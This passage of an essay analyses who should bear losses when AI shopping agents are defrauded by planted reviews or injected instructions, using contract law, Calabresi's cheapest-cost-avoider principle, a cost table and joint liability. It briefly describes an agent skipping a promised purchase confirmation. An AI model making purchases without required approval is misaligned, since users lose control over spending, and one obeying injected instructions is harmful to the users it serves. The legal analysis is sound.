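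An operator is in the most trouble if it promised to ask before every purchase and the agent skipped that step. The user could sue for breach of contract, which avoids the rule on lost money, although the cap might still apply. The operator's best defence is that the user would have approved the purchase anyway. This defence is quite believable when the attack was a planted claim, because the laptop was within the budget and the shop had a good review. It is less convincing if the confirmation screen would have shown something odd, such as a demand for payment in cryptocurrency. A user who had turned confirmations off could hardly blame the operator for not asking.

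### Making the cheapest preventer pay

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed deciding such cases by placing the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to prevent the accident, and society spends the least on accidents and prevention combined. The fraudster could prevent the laptop fraud at no cost, but liability is not an effective deterrent when the fraudster can't be found.

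The developer is often the next best choice. It can protect every user with one change, whereas millions of shoppers would each have to investigate unfamiliar shops. It can also learn from attacks on many users, which no single victim can do. This argument is strongest for injected instructions, because resistance to them depends heavily on how the developer trains the model.

The main objection is that no single party can do all the prevention. Platforms know which accounts look fake, operators decide what the agent may do without asking, and users can give the agent a payment card with a low limit. Suppose agents lose $40 million a year to fake shops, and that developers could prevent 70% of those losses for $6 million and forums could prevent 30% of the rest for $2 million.

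| Who acts | Cost of prevention | Remaining fraud | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $40 million | $40 million |
| Forums only | $2 million | $28 million | $30 million |
| Developers only | $6 million | $12 million | $18 million |
| Developers and forums | $8 million | $8.4 million | $16.4 million |

If the law could hold only one group liable, it should be the developers. But the cheapest result requires both developers and forums to act, and a forum that never pays for fraud has no financial reason to spend $2 million to prevent $3.6 million in losses. Users could also become careless if someone else always covered their losses.

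Developers who had to pay for every fraud might also stop their agents from reading forums, and they would not have to compensate users for losing the honest advice found there.

Contracts could solve part of the problem. Reddit already sells Google and OpenAI access to its posts, so those companies could pay Reddit to remove planted reviews faster. Small forums and volunteer software projects usually have no such deals.

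Another option is joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full amount from any responsible party and leaves that party to recover the others' shares from them. The EU's new product rules apply it when several businesses are liable. The Future of Life Institute's *Product Liability Model Bill* (2026) would authorise it for companies in the value chain of a frontier model that caused harm. The victim would no longer have to work out whether the developer or the operator was more at fault. But a forum that only hosts a review is probably not part of a model's value chain, and a state law based on the bill couldn't override Section 230.
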